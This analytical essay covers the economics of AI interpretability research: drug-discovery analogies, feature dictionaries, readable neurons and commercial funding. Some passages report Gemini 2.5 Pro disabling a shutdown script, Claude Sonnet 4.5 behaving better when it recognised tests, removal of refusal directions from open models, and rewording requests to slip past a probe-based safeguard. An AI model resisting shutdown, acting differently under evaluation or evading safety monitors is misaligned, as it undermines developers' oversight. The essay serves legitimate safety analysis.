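| How researchers found the drug | Swinney and Anthony, 1999–2008 | Eder and colleagues, 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecule aimed at a target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologic, such as an antibody | 25, counted separately | 33, counted as target-based |
| No target chosen first | 28, all called phenotypic screening | 33, of which 8 came from phenotypic screening |
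| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Eder and colleagues counted biologics as target-based because researchers usually design or select them to act on a known protein. If Swinney and Anthony had done the same, 42 of their 75 drugs (56%) would have been target-based, compared with 69% in the later study. Eder and colleagues also used the term "phenotypic screening" only for testing large numbers of mostly random compounds. They put 25 other drugs in a separate group because their developers had started from a compound already known to have some effect, such as a plant extract.

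The later study's extra five years also mattered. The typical drug in that study took 22 years from the first relevant publication to approval, and many of the tools for target-based work became available only between 1985 and 2000. Swinney and Anthony may have counted too early to see the results of that work.

Both studies count successes but not failures, so neither can show which approach earns more per dollar. They also confirm that a company can succeed without knowing how its drug works. Eder and colleagues found that the mechanism was unclear or unknown for nine of the 33 drugs discovered without a target. Swinney and Anthony's table, which the University of Trieste's *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?* reproduces, also has nine such drugs among its 28.

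Companies that came later benefited most clearly from knowing the target. Among drugs that followed an earlier one of the same kind, Swinney and Anthony counted 83 from target-based screening and 30 from phenotypic screening. Once one company has shown that acting on a protein helps patients, its competitors can aim at the same protein.

### Genetic evidence and the odds of success

A study of failures as well as successes gives a better idea of what knowledge of causes is worth. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, collected 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease from a commercial database. They then checked whether genetic studies had linked the gene for that target to the same disease or a very similar one. Their measure was relative success:

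RS = (X₁/N₁) / (X₀/N₀)

Among drug programmes that entered human trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to lead to an approved drug as those without it. Most of the difference appeared in the later trials, which test whether a drug works. This makes sense because about half of all drug failures are due to lack of efficacy, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*.

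Genetic support suggests that a gene affects a disease, which is much less than a full mechanism. A drug company also needs to know whether to increase or reduce the gene's activity, in which tissue and at what stage of the disease. Minikel and colleagues did not account for the direction of the effect. For many associations, they also had to estimate which gene was responsible, because a genetic study often identifies only a stretch of DNA. For inherited diseases with a well-established causal gene, relative success was 3.7, which suggests that firmer knowledge of the cause improves the odds further.

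Genes are better evidence of cause than most correlations because people inherit them before they become ill. A probe on an AI model is more like an ordinary correlation, since it can detect information that the model doesn't use. An experiment that changes a feature and observes the effect on the output is closer to genetic evidence. A vendor who wants to claim similar benefits should have such results.

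The study behind the 2.6 figure doesn't directly test what happens when a company uses genetics to choose its targets, because scientists discovered most of the genetic links after the drug programmes had begun. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) found that the advantage also held for later outcomes, but only where the evidence came from inherited diseases with a clear causal gene. Outsiders also have trouble checking the 2.6 figure because it depends on proprietary data, according to *ct-validation*, which offers an open version of the method.

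Genetic evidence alone is also a poor guide to drug targets. Of 217 genes that large genetic surveys had linked to type 2 diabetes before 2020, only one was the target of an approved drug and lacked stronger evidence from inherited forms of the disease.

Drug companies have been slow to act on this evidence. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for 4.8% of programmes then in trials and 4.2% of those that companies had dropped, a difference that could be due to chance. One reason is that programmes inspired by genetics have taken an average of 13 years to get from discovery to a first trial. Interpretability companies, which have to earn a return for their investors much sooner, can't count on customers changing their habits quickly even if the benefits are real.

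### What better odds are worth

Suppose a drug programme costs $100 million and earns $1.5 billion if it succeeds. A programme without genetic support might have a 6% chance of success, somewhat below the industry average of about 10%. Multiplying by 2.6 gives 15.6% for a programme with support. The average results are:

- without support: 0.06 × $1,500 million − $100 million = −$10 million
- with support: 0.156 × $1,500 million − $100 million = $134 million

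The company would still fail more than five times out of six, but on average the investment would make a large profit instead of a loss. If it would otherwise invest in nothing, it could pay up to $134 million for information that leads it to the better programme. This example ignores the years of waiting for revenue. It also assumes that the company spends the full $100 million on every failure, whereas real companies stop many programmes early.

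How much the information is worth depends on what each attempt costs and earns. If a developer can fine-tune a chatbot for $10,000 and a successful version is worth $150,000, the same odds give an average loss of $1,000 or an average gain of $13,400. The developer should pay at most $13,400 to find the better option, which is only slightly more than a year's subscription to Goodfire's Silico for one person. It could also try several versions and keep the one that works. A developer planning a $100 million training run has much more reason to pay for better odds, although it can test ideas on small models first and return to a saved checkpoint if the run goes wrong.

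### Thalidomide

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. The US Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug companies to prove through better testing that their products worked, but it did not require them to explain how.

Doctors later found that thalidomide helped with a painful complication of leprosy and with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Chemists altered the molecule to make lenalidomide, which became one of the best-selling cancer drugs. All this happened before anyone knew what thalidomide acted on in the body.

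In 2010, researchers in Japan led by Hiroshi Handa discovered that thalidomide binds to a protein called cereblon, part of the system cells use to mark proteins for destruction. Other teams showed in 2014 that lenalidomide makes cereblon mark two proteins that myeloma cells need. In 2018, researchers linked thalidomide's birth defects to the destruction of another protein, SALL4, which is important for limb development.

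Chemists could now use the same system deliberately. They design molecules with one end that attaches to cereblon and another that attaches to a protein involved in a disease, so that the cell destroys that protein. Most ordinary drugs have to block the part of a protein that carries out its function, and many proteins have no suitable place to block. These drugs, called protein degraders, only have to attach to the protein, so they make many more diseases treatable. Several companies have tested these degraders in patients.

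Companies therefore didn't need to know the mechanism to sell thalidomide or develop lenalidomide, but knowing it greatly expanded what chemists could try next. It also explained why some safety tests could have been misleading. Mice and rats are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are, partly because their versions of these proteins differ slightly, so a company that tested the drug only on pregnant mice might have concluded that it was safe.

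### How AI models differ from drugs

The comparison with drugs is weakest on testing because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise a test and behave better during it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. That makes looking inside the model more valuable. A general-purpose model also has no short list of approved uses, so its developer can't test each use as London recommends.

However, testing a model is much cheaper than testing a drug. A late-stage drug trial can take years, while a developer can run thousands of tests on a model in an afternoon and change it the next day. Understanding the mechanism is therefore less valuable for models than for drugs when the faults are ordinary and visible in the output.

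Patents give a drug company years to recover its research spending, but they usually protect a particular molecule. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected Amgen's claim to all antibodies that lower cholesterol by attaching to certain parts of the protein PCSK9 and blocking it. Amgen could still hold a patent on its own antibody. An AI developer that discovers why a model fails has even less to patent. It can profit from the discovery by keeping it secret or using it before competitors do.

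Human biology also changes very slowly. Cereblon worked the same way in 2010 as in 1957, so chemists could still use the discovery 53 years after thalidomide went on sale. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models within months, and a probe or feature dictionary for one model doesn't work on the next. Findings about how models in general learn should last longer. The closest match to drug research is a disease marker that scientists find by studying an AI biology model, because the finding is about the human body and remains useful after the model is obsolete.

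Liability gives drug companies another reason to understand their products. They have to report side effects after approval, and patients can sue a company that failed to warn them of a danger. Courts are still working out who should pay when an AI model causes harm. A developer that expects to bear little of the cost has less reason to pay to investigate a fault it could hide with a filter. This could change if insurers charged less to developers that can explain their models' failures, or if courts asked whether a developer had looked for a fault with available tools.

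## Open and proprietary release of tools and feature dictionaries

Patents protect little of what interpretability researchers discover, so a company controls its work mainly by choosing what to publish. For example, it can publish a feature dictionary and charge for the machines that run it.

### The parts and what they cost

| Part | Main cost of producing it | How easily others can copy it |
|---|---|---|
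| Code | Researchers' time | Easily once published, and sometimes from a paper alone |
| Feature dictionary | Computing and storage | As easily as any file, but it works only with the model it came from |
| Feature labels | Having a language model read examples | By copying the text or generating new labels |
| Probe weights | Labelled examples | Very easily, since a linear probe is a few thousand numbers |
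| Computing platform | Engineers and AI chips, for as long as the service runs | Only by building another one |

For a model with 4,096 activations per token, an SAE with 32,768 features has about 268 million parameters and, at two bytes each, takes up about half a gigabyte. A probe on the same model takes up about 8 kilobytes. If labelling a feature with a language model cost one cent, labelling all of the SAE's features would cost about $330, and labelling the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost $340,000. These labels can be wrong. For example, Astral Codex Ten mentions a feature that researchers thought meant "God" but that might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

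Training dictionaries for every layer of several models costs more. For Gemma Scope, released in 2024, Google DeepMind used over a fifth as much computation as it took to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Renting chips for that much computation today would cost about $110,000, by a rough estimate. Storing the activations at two cents per gigabyte per month would cost about $450,000 a month, but Google owns its storage and pays less. A company that needs only one layer of one model can spend a tiny fraction of this.

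### What each organisation releases

Google DeepMind has released some of the largest dictionaries for free. The original Gemma Scope SAEs are under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows any use, including commercial use, if the user credits Google. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models. Transcoders resemble SAEs but learn to imitate the computation of part of a layer. Anyone using either set also needs the model itself, and Google licenses Gemma 2 and 3 under its own terms, with a list of prohibited uses. Google benefits from outside research on its models, which its staff can apply to Gemini, and from a supply of researchers who already know its tools.

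Llama Scope, also from 2024, is a set of 256 SAEs covering every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained them so that other researchers wouldn't have to repeat the work. The model's licence again matters, since Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

Neuronpedia hosts over five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data, including Gemma Scope 2 and more recent circuit-tracing work by OpenMOSS. Its code is open source under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuronpedia's collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF, a publicly funded American project that runs large open models so that researchers can study their internals. NDIF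 could take some customers from a paid platform, at least among academics.

Chinese companies supply many of the models these tools are used on. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Goodfire's researchers based much of their recent work on Qwen models and on Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

Anthropic publishes its methods but does not release its feature dictionaries for Claude. In 2025 it described circuit tracing, which follows how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and to the output. Participants in its fellows programme then helped release open-source code for circuit tracing on small open models such as Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic also shares early results in *Circuits Updates* (2026) and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting.

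Anthropic put a sample of Claude 3 Sonnet's features online. A commenter on *I am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a LessWrong post, noted that visitors could browse 1,000 random features from each SAE, about 0.003% of the largest dictionary. Another remembered clicking on a feature shortly after the release and seeing only a job advertisement. Recruitment is a plausible reason to publish research, but it doesn't require publishing the whole dictionary.

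A competitor could not run Anthropic's feature dictionary without Claude's activations, so Anthropic would lose few direct sales by releasing it. But the file's size would reveal how many activations Claude computes per token, and the labels might show attackers which concepts Claude's safeguards depend on. Anthropic could avoid most of these problems by letting outside auditors use the dictionary under a confidentiality agreement.

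Goodfire has released the SAEs from its Ember service but keeps its Silico platform closed. It also publishes a lot of research, with seven entries in its list of publications between May 7 and June 11, 2026.

### Giving away one product to sell another

A free dictionary can raise demand for a paid platform. Suppose a customer would pay at most $20,000 in total for a dictionary and the computing service that makes it useful. The customer will pay up to $20,000 for the service if the dictionary is free, but only $15,000 if the dictionary costs $5,000.

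Alibaba is doing something similar with its chips. Its chip division has opened parts of its Sail software so that developers can move their applications to Alibaba's processors more easily, according to Hardwareluxx's *Qwen 3.8*. Other parts of Sail remain closed.

This strategy suits Goodfire because it could hardly charge much for a Llama dictionary when Fudan offers 256 for free. Its customers pay for engineers and machines, which Goodfire doesn't give away by releasing dictionaries. But free dictionaries also help Goodfire's competitors, including its customers' own engineers, so the strategy works only if Silico is better than what those competitors could build themselves.

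### Whether publication makes AI safer

In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* whether the field was helping developers build more capable models faster than it was making them safe. Researchers who understand networks better can design better ones. They thought the answer varied by finding, and recommended publishing work widely if it had little potential to increase capabilities and showing riskier work to a small, trusted group first. Around the same time, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, warned that successful interpretability research could become dangerous because it could help developers build more capable models.

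The H3 layer, which drew on research into induction heads, shows that this can happen, but it has probably contributed much less to overall progress than larger training runs have.

The benefits of publication are easier to demonstrate. Two of the most important negative results about SAEs, AxBench and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, used Gemma Scope. Google's release let outsiders show that its own dictionaries often did worse than simple methods. If Google had kept them private, customers might have spent several more years buying products based on SAEs. Published methods also let others replicate work without the original files. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* rebuilt Anthropic's method and tested it on a mechanism that researchers already understood.

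Open dictionaries could also help people remove a model's safeguards, for example by turning down features for refusal, but they add little to the existing risk. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could stop 13 open models from refusing harmful requests without a dictionary. They removed a single direction from each model's activations, which they found by comparing activations on harmful and harmless prompts. A vendor can block such edits on a model it hosts, but not on a downloaded copy.

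There is a stronger case for keeping the probe weights from a working safeguard secret. An attacker with both the probe and the model can keep rewriting a request until its score falls below the alarm threshold, without alerting anyone. Google could publish how it built its probes for Gemini without enabling this attack.

### The claim that neurons are already readable

Dictionaries became popular because researchers thought that a model's own neurons were too confusing to read. A neuron is one of the units in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part that works on each token separately. In many recent language models, it does this:

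a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

h' = h + aw

The neuron has three learned lists of weights, g, u and w. Its activation is a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where h is the layer's activations and SiLU(z) is z × sigmoid(z). The neuron then adds a × w to h. With h = (0.8, 0.2), g = (2, 0) and u = (0, −5), SiLU(g·h) is about 1.33 and u·h is −1, so a is about −1.33. Since a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, researchers describe each neuron as having two poles, which may have different meanings.

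In 2024, Anthropic said that each concept is spread across many neurons and that each neuron helps represent many concepts. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata, whose work interested OpenAI during its talks with Goodfire, disputed this on October 15, 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that most neurons have one main function and that researchers can study them directly.

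Cammarata now rejects a view he helped create. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. He now thinks it detects pointed, V-like shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new model's. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

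In language models, he found that neurons often start with one meaning and expand to related ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to encoded web addresses. When he translated the Bengali and decoded the addresses, he found that they also contained "pr" words.

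His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B gave these estimates:

| Neuron poles | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

Cammarata warns that the shares depend on how many weak activations the researcher includes and on what the researcher treats as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and stories about other voyages. He included the overall score partly because early reviewers wanted a number.

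In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI had a language model explain each neuron in GPT-2-XL and then predict the neuron's activations from the explanation. Only 1.7% of neurons passed, even by the project's most generous measure. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the difference, but a much looser standard could explain part of it. Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point on his blog, thezvi, about the often-quoted jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also compares different models.

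### Goodfire's tests

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The Goodfire team, which includes Cammarata, used a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and put an atlas of the model's neurons online.

They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran. This raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by only 2.9%. The model therefore depends mostly on strong activations, which are the easiest to describe. Because the loss is an average, the effect on a rare task could still be large. A developer that could predict which neurons will be weak could also skip them and run the model for less money, which is the kind of use Hobbhahn and Chan worried about.

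The team then traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped each neuron's strong activations by function. Most neurons had only one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, occasionally had a separate function related to tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions:

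- A language model used them to tell whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- When the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, this repaired 73% of the damage that they could have repaired.
- Agents used them to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

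The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in the western United States" would score well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The 73% figure is better evidence, since a vague description would predict the wrong activation strengths, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated meanings.

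### Objections and independent evidence

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'…*. He thinks Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look like mixtures to him. This is a serious problem for a claim that rests on human judgement, because anyone who looks long enough can find something in common between almost any two things. Predicting new examples, as Tigges and colleagues did, is the right response.

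Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture. The Hindustan Times illustrates his worry with a neuron for pointed objects, which could help carry out a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Neither neuron's description would reveal this. The picture is also incomplete because 2–4% of poles remain unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles, which leaves 65,000 to 130,000 unexplained.

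testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the results apply to their unpublished architectures, though some of the work probably transfers. The post also recalls that the field originally hoped to anticipate harmful behaviour before it appeared. Descriptions based on existing text may be a poor guide to how a neuron behaves in a situation that the text doesn't include.

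Other researchers have still reached similar conclusions. In January, months before Cammarata's essay, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reported that tracing a model's computation through its neurons needed no more units than tracing it through SAE features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two Anthropic researchers, one of them in the company's fellows programme, studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the model's activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to represent two unrelated concepts if judged only by the texts that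 activate it, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. The findings support part of Cammarata's argument but don't remove Nanda's worry about combinations.

### What a closed dictionary would still be worth

If the claim holds, a company no longer has to train an SAE to find units it can label in a model's MLP layers, because the neurons come with the downloaded model. Describing all 3.3 million poles in Qwen3-32B would cost about $33,000 at one cent each, or $330,000 if agents spent ten cents on experiments for each one. A vendor could not charge much more than that for a closed set of descriptions, and a free atlas would reduce the price further.

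Companies can already use neurons in place of feature dictionaries for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their descriptions and effects, without training anything or using labelled examples. These neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a trained probe is still usually the better choice for a company that wants an accurate monitor. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons had in the original model, so one public atlas of a model's neurons might serve many companies that fine-tune it.

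A trained dictionary could keep its value for parts of the network outside the MLPs. Neurons describe what the MLPs compute, but much information also moves through attention and the activations passed between layers. Dan Balsam of Goodfire told The Cognitive Revolution that he expects researchers to need different tools for each of these. Dictionaries for biology models may also last longer as products, since a language model can't label an unfamiliar DNA pattern just by reading it, and labeling it may require paying for laboratory work.

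Neuron descriptions for a closed model such as Claude would be useful to the developer and its auditors, but outsiders could not use them without access to the model's internals. The developer would still have a reason to keep them private, because they could reveal how its safeguards work.

Goodfire already gives its SAEs away, so it would lose little if dictionaries became cheaper. It could gain a good deal if researchers ran neuron experiments "at agentic scale", as Cammarata wants, because Silico sells agents that run experiments on models. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in persuading people that neurons are readable, which makes the work by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap especially useful.

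Customers also have reason to be cautious about paying for any one way of describing a model's internals. Goodfire sold SAE features in 2024. Its *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026) called the evidence for curved structures in models "abundant and undeniable", and by October its researchers were recommending neurons. These ideas can all be partly right, but a customer who had bought a large proprietary dictionary in 2024 would now have a dictionary for an outdated model, built from units that the vendor no longer prioritizes.

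## Whether commercial money changes what the field studies

Customers, investors and developers have paid for interpretability in at least ten ways, but they rarely needed anyone to understand a model in depth. The user is usually a frontier developer when the work matters most for safety.

| Case | Who pays | What they receive | Was understanding the model necessary? | Independent evidence | Use for safety-critical goals |
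|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and monitoring software | Banks, insurers and companies that run AI applications | Reasons for decisions, and alerts | For explanations, but rarely for monitoring | Good on the methods' limits, poor on their benefits | Slight |
| Feature steering | Software developers | Control of tone and subject | No | Good, and mostly unfavourable | Some, in audits |
| Probe for personal data | Rakuten | A cheap detector | No | None, because the messages are private | Slight |
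| Probes for misuse | Google and Anthropic | A cheap first check on requests | No | Limited | Considerable against human attackers, less against deceptive models |
| Finding faults in data and models | Goodfire's subscribers and clients | The likely cause of a fault | Partly | Mixed | Considerable, if it works on concealed faults |
| Training on internal signals | Mainly Goodfire's investors | Fewer false claims, less cheating | Partly | A few outside tests, with mixed results | Could help or do damage |
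| Scientific findings | Research partners, on undisclosed terms | Hypotheses and candidate materials | Sometimes | Very little | Slight |
| Goodfire's work at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Monitoring of training runs | Not yet known | None yet | Considerable |
| Developers' audits of their own models | The developers | A check on good behaviour in tests | Partly | Little | Considerable |
| Free dictionaries and tools | Developers, governments and donors | Shared research material | Not to use them | Good | Considerable, since outsiders can check claims |

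### Faults that have no ordinary buyer

Customers pay to fix faults they know about, can measure and see often. A highly capable model that deceived its developers might do so rarely, perhaps only when the stakes were high, and nobody has a trusted set of examples for testing a deception detector. The worry is that researchers will work on what customers pay for and study deception less than they otherwise would.

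It is much easier to measure how well a detector finds phone numbers than to show that a model rarely deceives. If one message in 100 contains a phone number, a sample of 10,000 messages has about 100 of them, enough to show that a detector finds 90% of phone numbers, give or take six percentage points. A developer that checks n interactions for deception and finds none can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million checks, and even then the result assumes that the checker recognises deception and that the model behaves the same way when someone is checking.

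Failures also differ in whom they harm. A company that leaks its customers' phone numbers will suffer for it. If a model deceived its developer and caused a disaster, most of the victims would be people who had never bought anything from the developer or the company using the model. A firm that uses a model to answer emails has little reason to pay to prevent such a disaster, especially when its competitors would share the benefit. Frontier developers have more reason to pay, but there are only a handful of them.

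### Signs of an effect

If customers' money were changing the field, researchers would move to companies and change what they study, and a larger share of papers would address problems whose solutions can be sold. Companies would withhold more of their results, and the people who examine models would come to depend on the developers who own those models.

Some researchers have moved to interpretability startups. When Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025, six of the first 25 authors worked at Apollo Research, five at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and only one at an interpretability startup, Leap Laboratories. Two of the Apollo authors, Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, later joined Goodfire. Goodfire says its staff also includes professors on leave and founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and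 OpenAI.

Researchers can keep working on the same subject when they change employer. At Apollo, Sharkey and Bushnaq worked on splitting a network's parameters into simpler parts, and they continued at Goodfire. This is basic research with no obvious customer. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, lists it in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a promising route to fully understanding neural networks. Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the Apollo work, went to Google DeepMind and helped write the company's argument for giving up full understanding as the main goal.

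A count of papers by topic and funder would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one. Sorting the papers would be difficult, as three Goodfire publications from June 2026 show. One is about predicting what a dataset will teach a model, which is close to what the company sells. Another proposes a way to monitor whether a model recognises that it is being tested, which is a safety problem. The third is about why larger models learn more.

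The count would also need a comparison group. Suppose that the share of papers on safety-critical problems fell from 40% to 25% among researchers who joined companies, and from 40% to 28% among similar researchers who stayed in universities and non-profits. The move would then explain about 3 points of the 15-point drop, and something that affected both groups would explain the other 12.

Tom McGrath of Goodfire told The Cognitive Revolution that the company is "more cagey than is natural or comfortable for me as a scientist" about its training methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety. If a line of research turned out to be dangerous and Goodfire had already published everything except the last step, it could not take the work back. Dan Balsam added that Goodfire wants to work in public as far as it can, and would share a solution to alignment instead of keeping it for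 profit. Outsiders can't tell whether Goodfire is withholding a particular result for commercial reasons or for safety.

Goodfire also depends on the developers whose models it examines, and its findings at OpenAI go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, according to IT之家. University groups have no customers but depend on developers in a similar way, because they work largely on models that Google, Meta and Alibaba chose to release.

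### How much money there is

Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. Much of that growth came before Goodfire's larger funding rounds, so developers, universities and donors must have paid for most of it. The field received tens of millions of dollars during the early enthusiasm for feature dictionaries, according to Astral Codex Ten.

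Few funders report what they spend on interpretability alone. The available figures cover different periods and purposes:

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's investors, 2024–2026 | About $207 million | One company's research, engineering, computing and sales |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals | About $40 million planned over five months | 21 areas of technical AI safety research |
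| The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, 2025 | £15 million at launch (about $20 million) | Alignment research of many kinds |
| US National Science Foundation grant for NDIF | $9 million | Computing and software for studying large open models |

The last three add up to about $69 million, a third of what Goodfire has raised, and much of that $69 million pays for work on other subjects. These three don't include all philanthropic and government funding, and developers don't publish their interpretability teams' budgets. Still, Goodfire's money has clearly become a large part of the field's funding.

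*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on "pragmatic" interpretability, which applies simple tools to specific safety problems. If each costs $500,000 a year in pay and computing, the group costs $15–30 million a year. Goodfire's $150 million funding round could pay for the group for five to ten years.

Charitable money has commercial ties too, so a researcher who avoids venture capital may still depend on people with a stake in AI developers. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was an early investor in Anthropic. Eric Schmidt invested in Goodfire, and his philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, funds AI safety research. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business are among the partners in the British Alignment Project.

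### What commercial work can contribute

The main argument for commercial work is that it can fund research nobody would buy. When Goodfire announced its $150 million round, it wrote that the field would not exist without basic research and that the company would keep doing some. It also runs a fellowship programme for interpretability researchers and has given guest lectures at Stanford. But investors have probably paid for most of this so far, since the company has not reported enough revenue to support it. They can wait several years, but they will eventually want the research to help sell something.

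Customers also supply tests that researchers would not have designed, such as the Rakuten messages on which SAE features unexpectedly beat ordinary probes. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind researchers who are sceptical of SAEs mention that result as an interesting exception to their own findings, but note that it disappears on English data.

Some products serve both customers and safety. Reward hacking is common enough for developers to pay for a monitor, and an agent that hides its cheating is somewhat like a model that hides its aims. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic used a linear probe to measure how often Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was in a test, and found that it did so 8–17% of the time. Engineers who build a system to run probes that need little compute on customers' traffic can also use it for this kind of safety measurement.

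Balsam makes a related argument about training on internal signals. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire sells monitors that run while a model is in use, so it would destroy part of its own business if its training methods made models impossible to monitor. This gives Goodfire a real incentive, but only to protect the monitors that customers pay for. A training method could damage a detector for deception without any customer noticing, while a detector for false claims kept working perfectly.

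### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has no product revenue of its own, but in December 2025 it announced a change similar to the one people fear commercial money will cause. It gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and now starts from a safety problem. It then chooses a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that would show progress on the problem. One example is Anthropic's blind audit of a model with a hidden objective. The team tries the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

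The team attributes the change partly to its own disappointing results. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from testing SAEs on actual tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget selected knowledge, though they were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

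A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the team's willingness to rely on simple methods. The model was solving mathematics problems and had been told that it would shut down before finishing them. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes did. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took precedence. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to say that shutting down took priority over everything else, the model always complied, and they did not need to examine its activations.

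In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team denies that it is trying to prove itself useful to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to choose its work. Employees might say this whether or not it was true, and Google does benefit from the team's probes for Gemini. But the team also names people outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper, Jacob Steinhardt and Buck Shlegeris, who had argued for much the same approach earlier and had no Google product to support.

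The announcement drew objections. One commenter doubted that researchers can plan important discoveries around their expected uses, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do so. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* calls the approach "quietly broken" and criticises its reliance on chosen downstream measures. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. The team recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is leading anywhere.

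The team's favourite example partly supports the critics. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse when it no longer recognised tests. This work began when Jack Lindsey's five-person team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating tests as real use. They were not trying to improve a score, but they had early access to a new frontier model, where curiosity is more likely to lead to a discovery than on a small model that hundreds of people have already studied.

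### Whether to keep trying for full understanding

Gao published his defence of the ambitious programme the same month, as a personal view. He compares it to using a debugger, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once, whereas a programmer who relies on print statements learns a little from each run. He also expects future systems to differ greatly from present ones, and argues that a developer who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict when it will fail.

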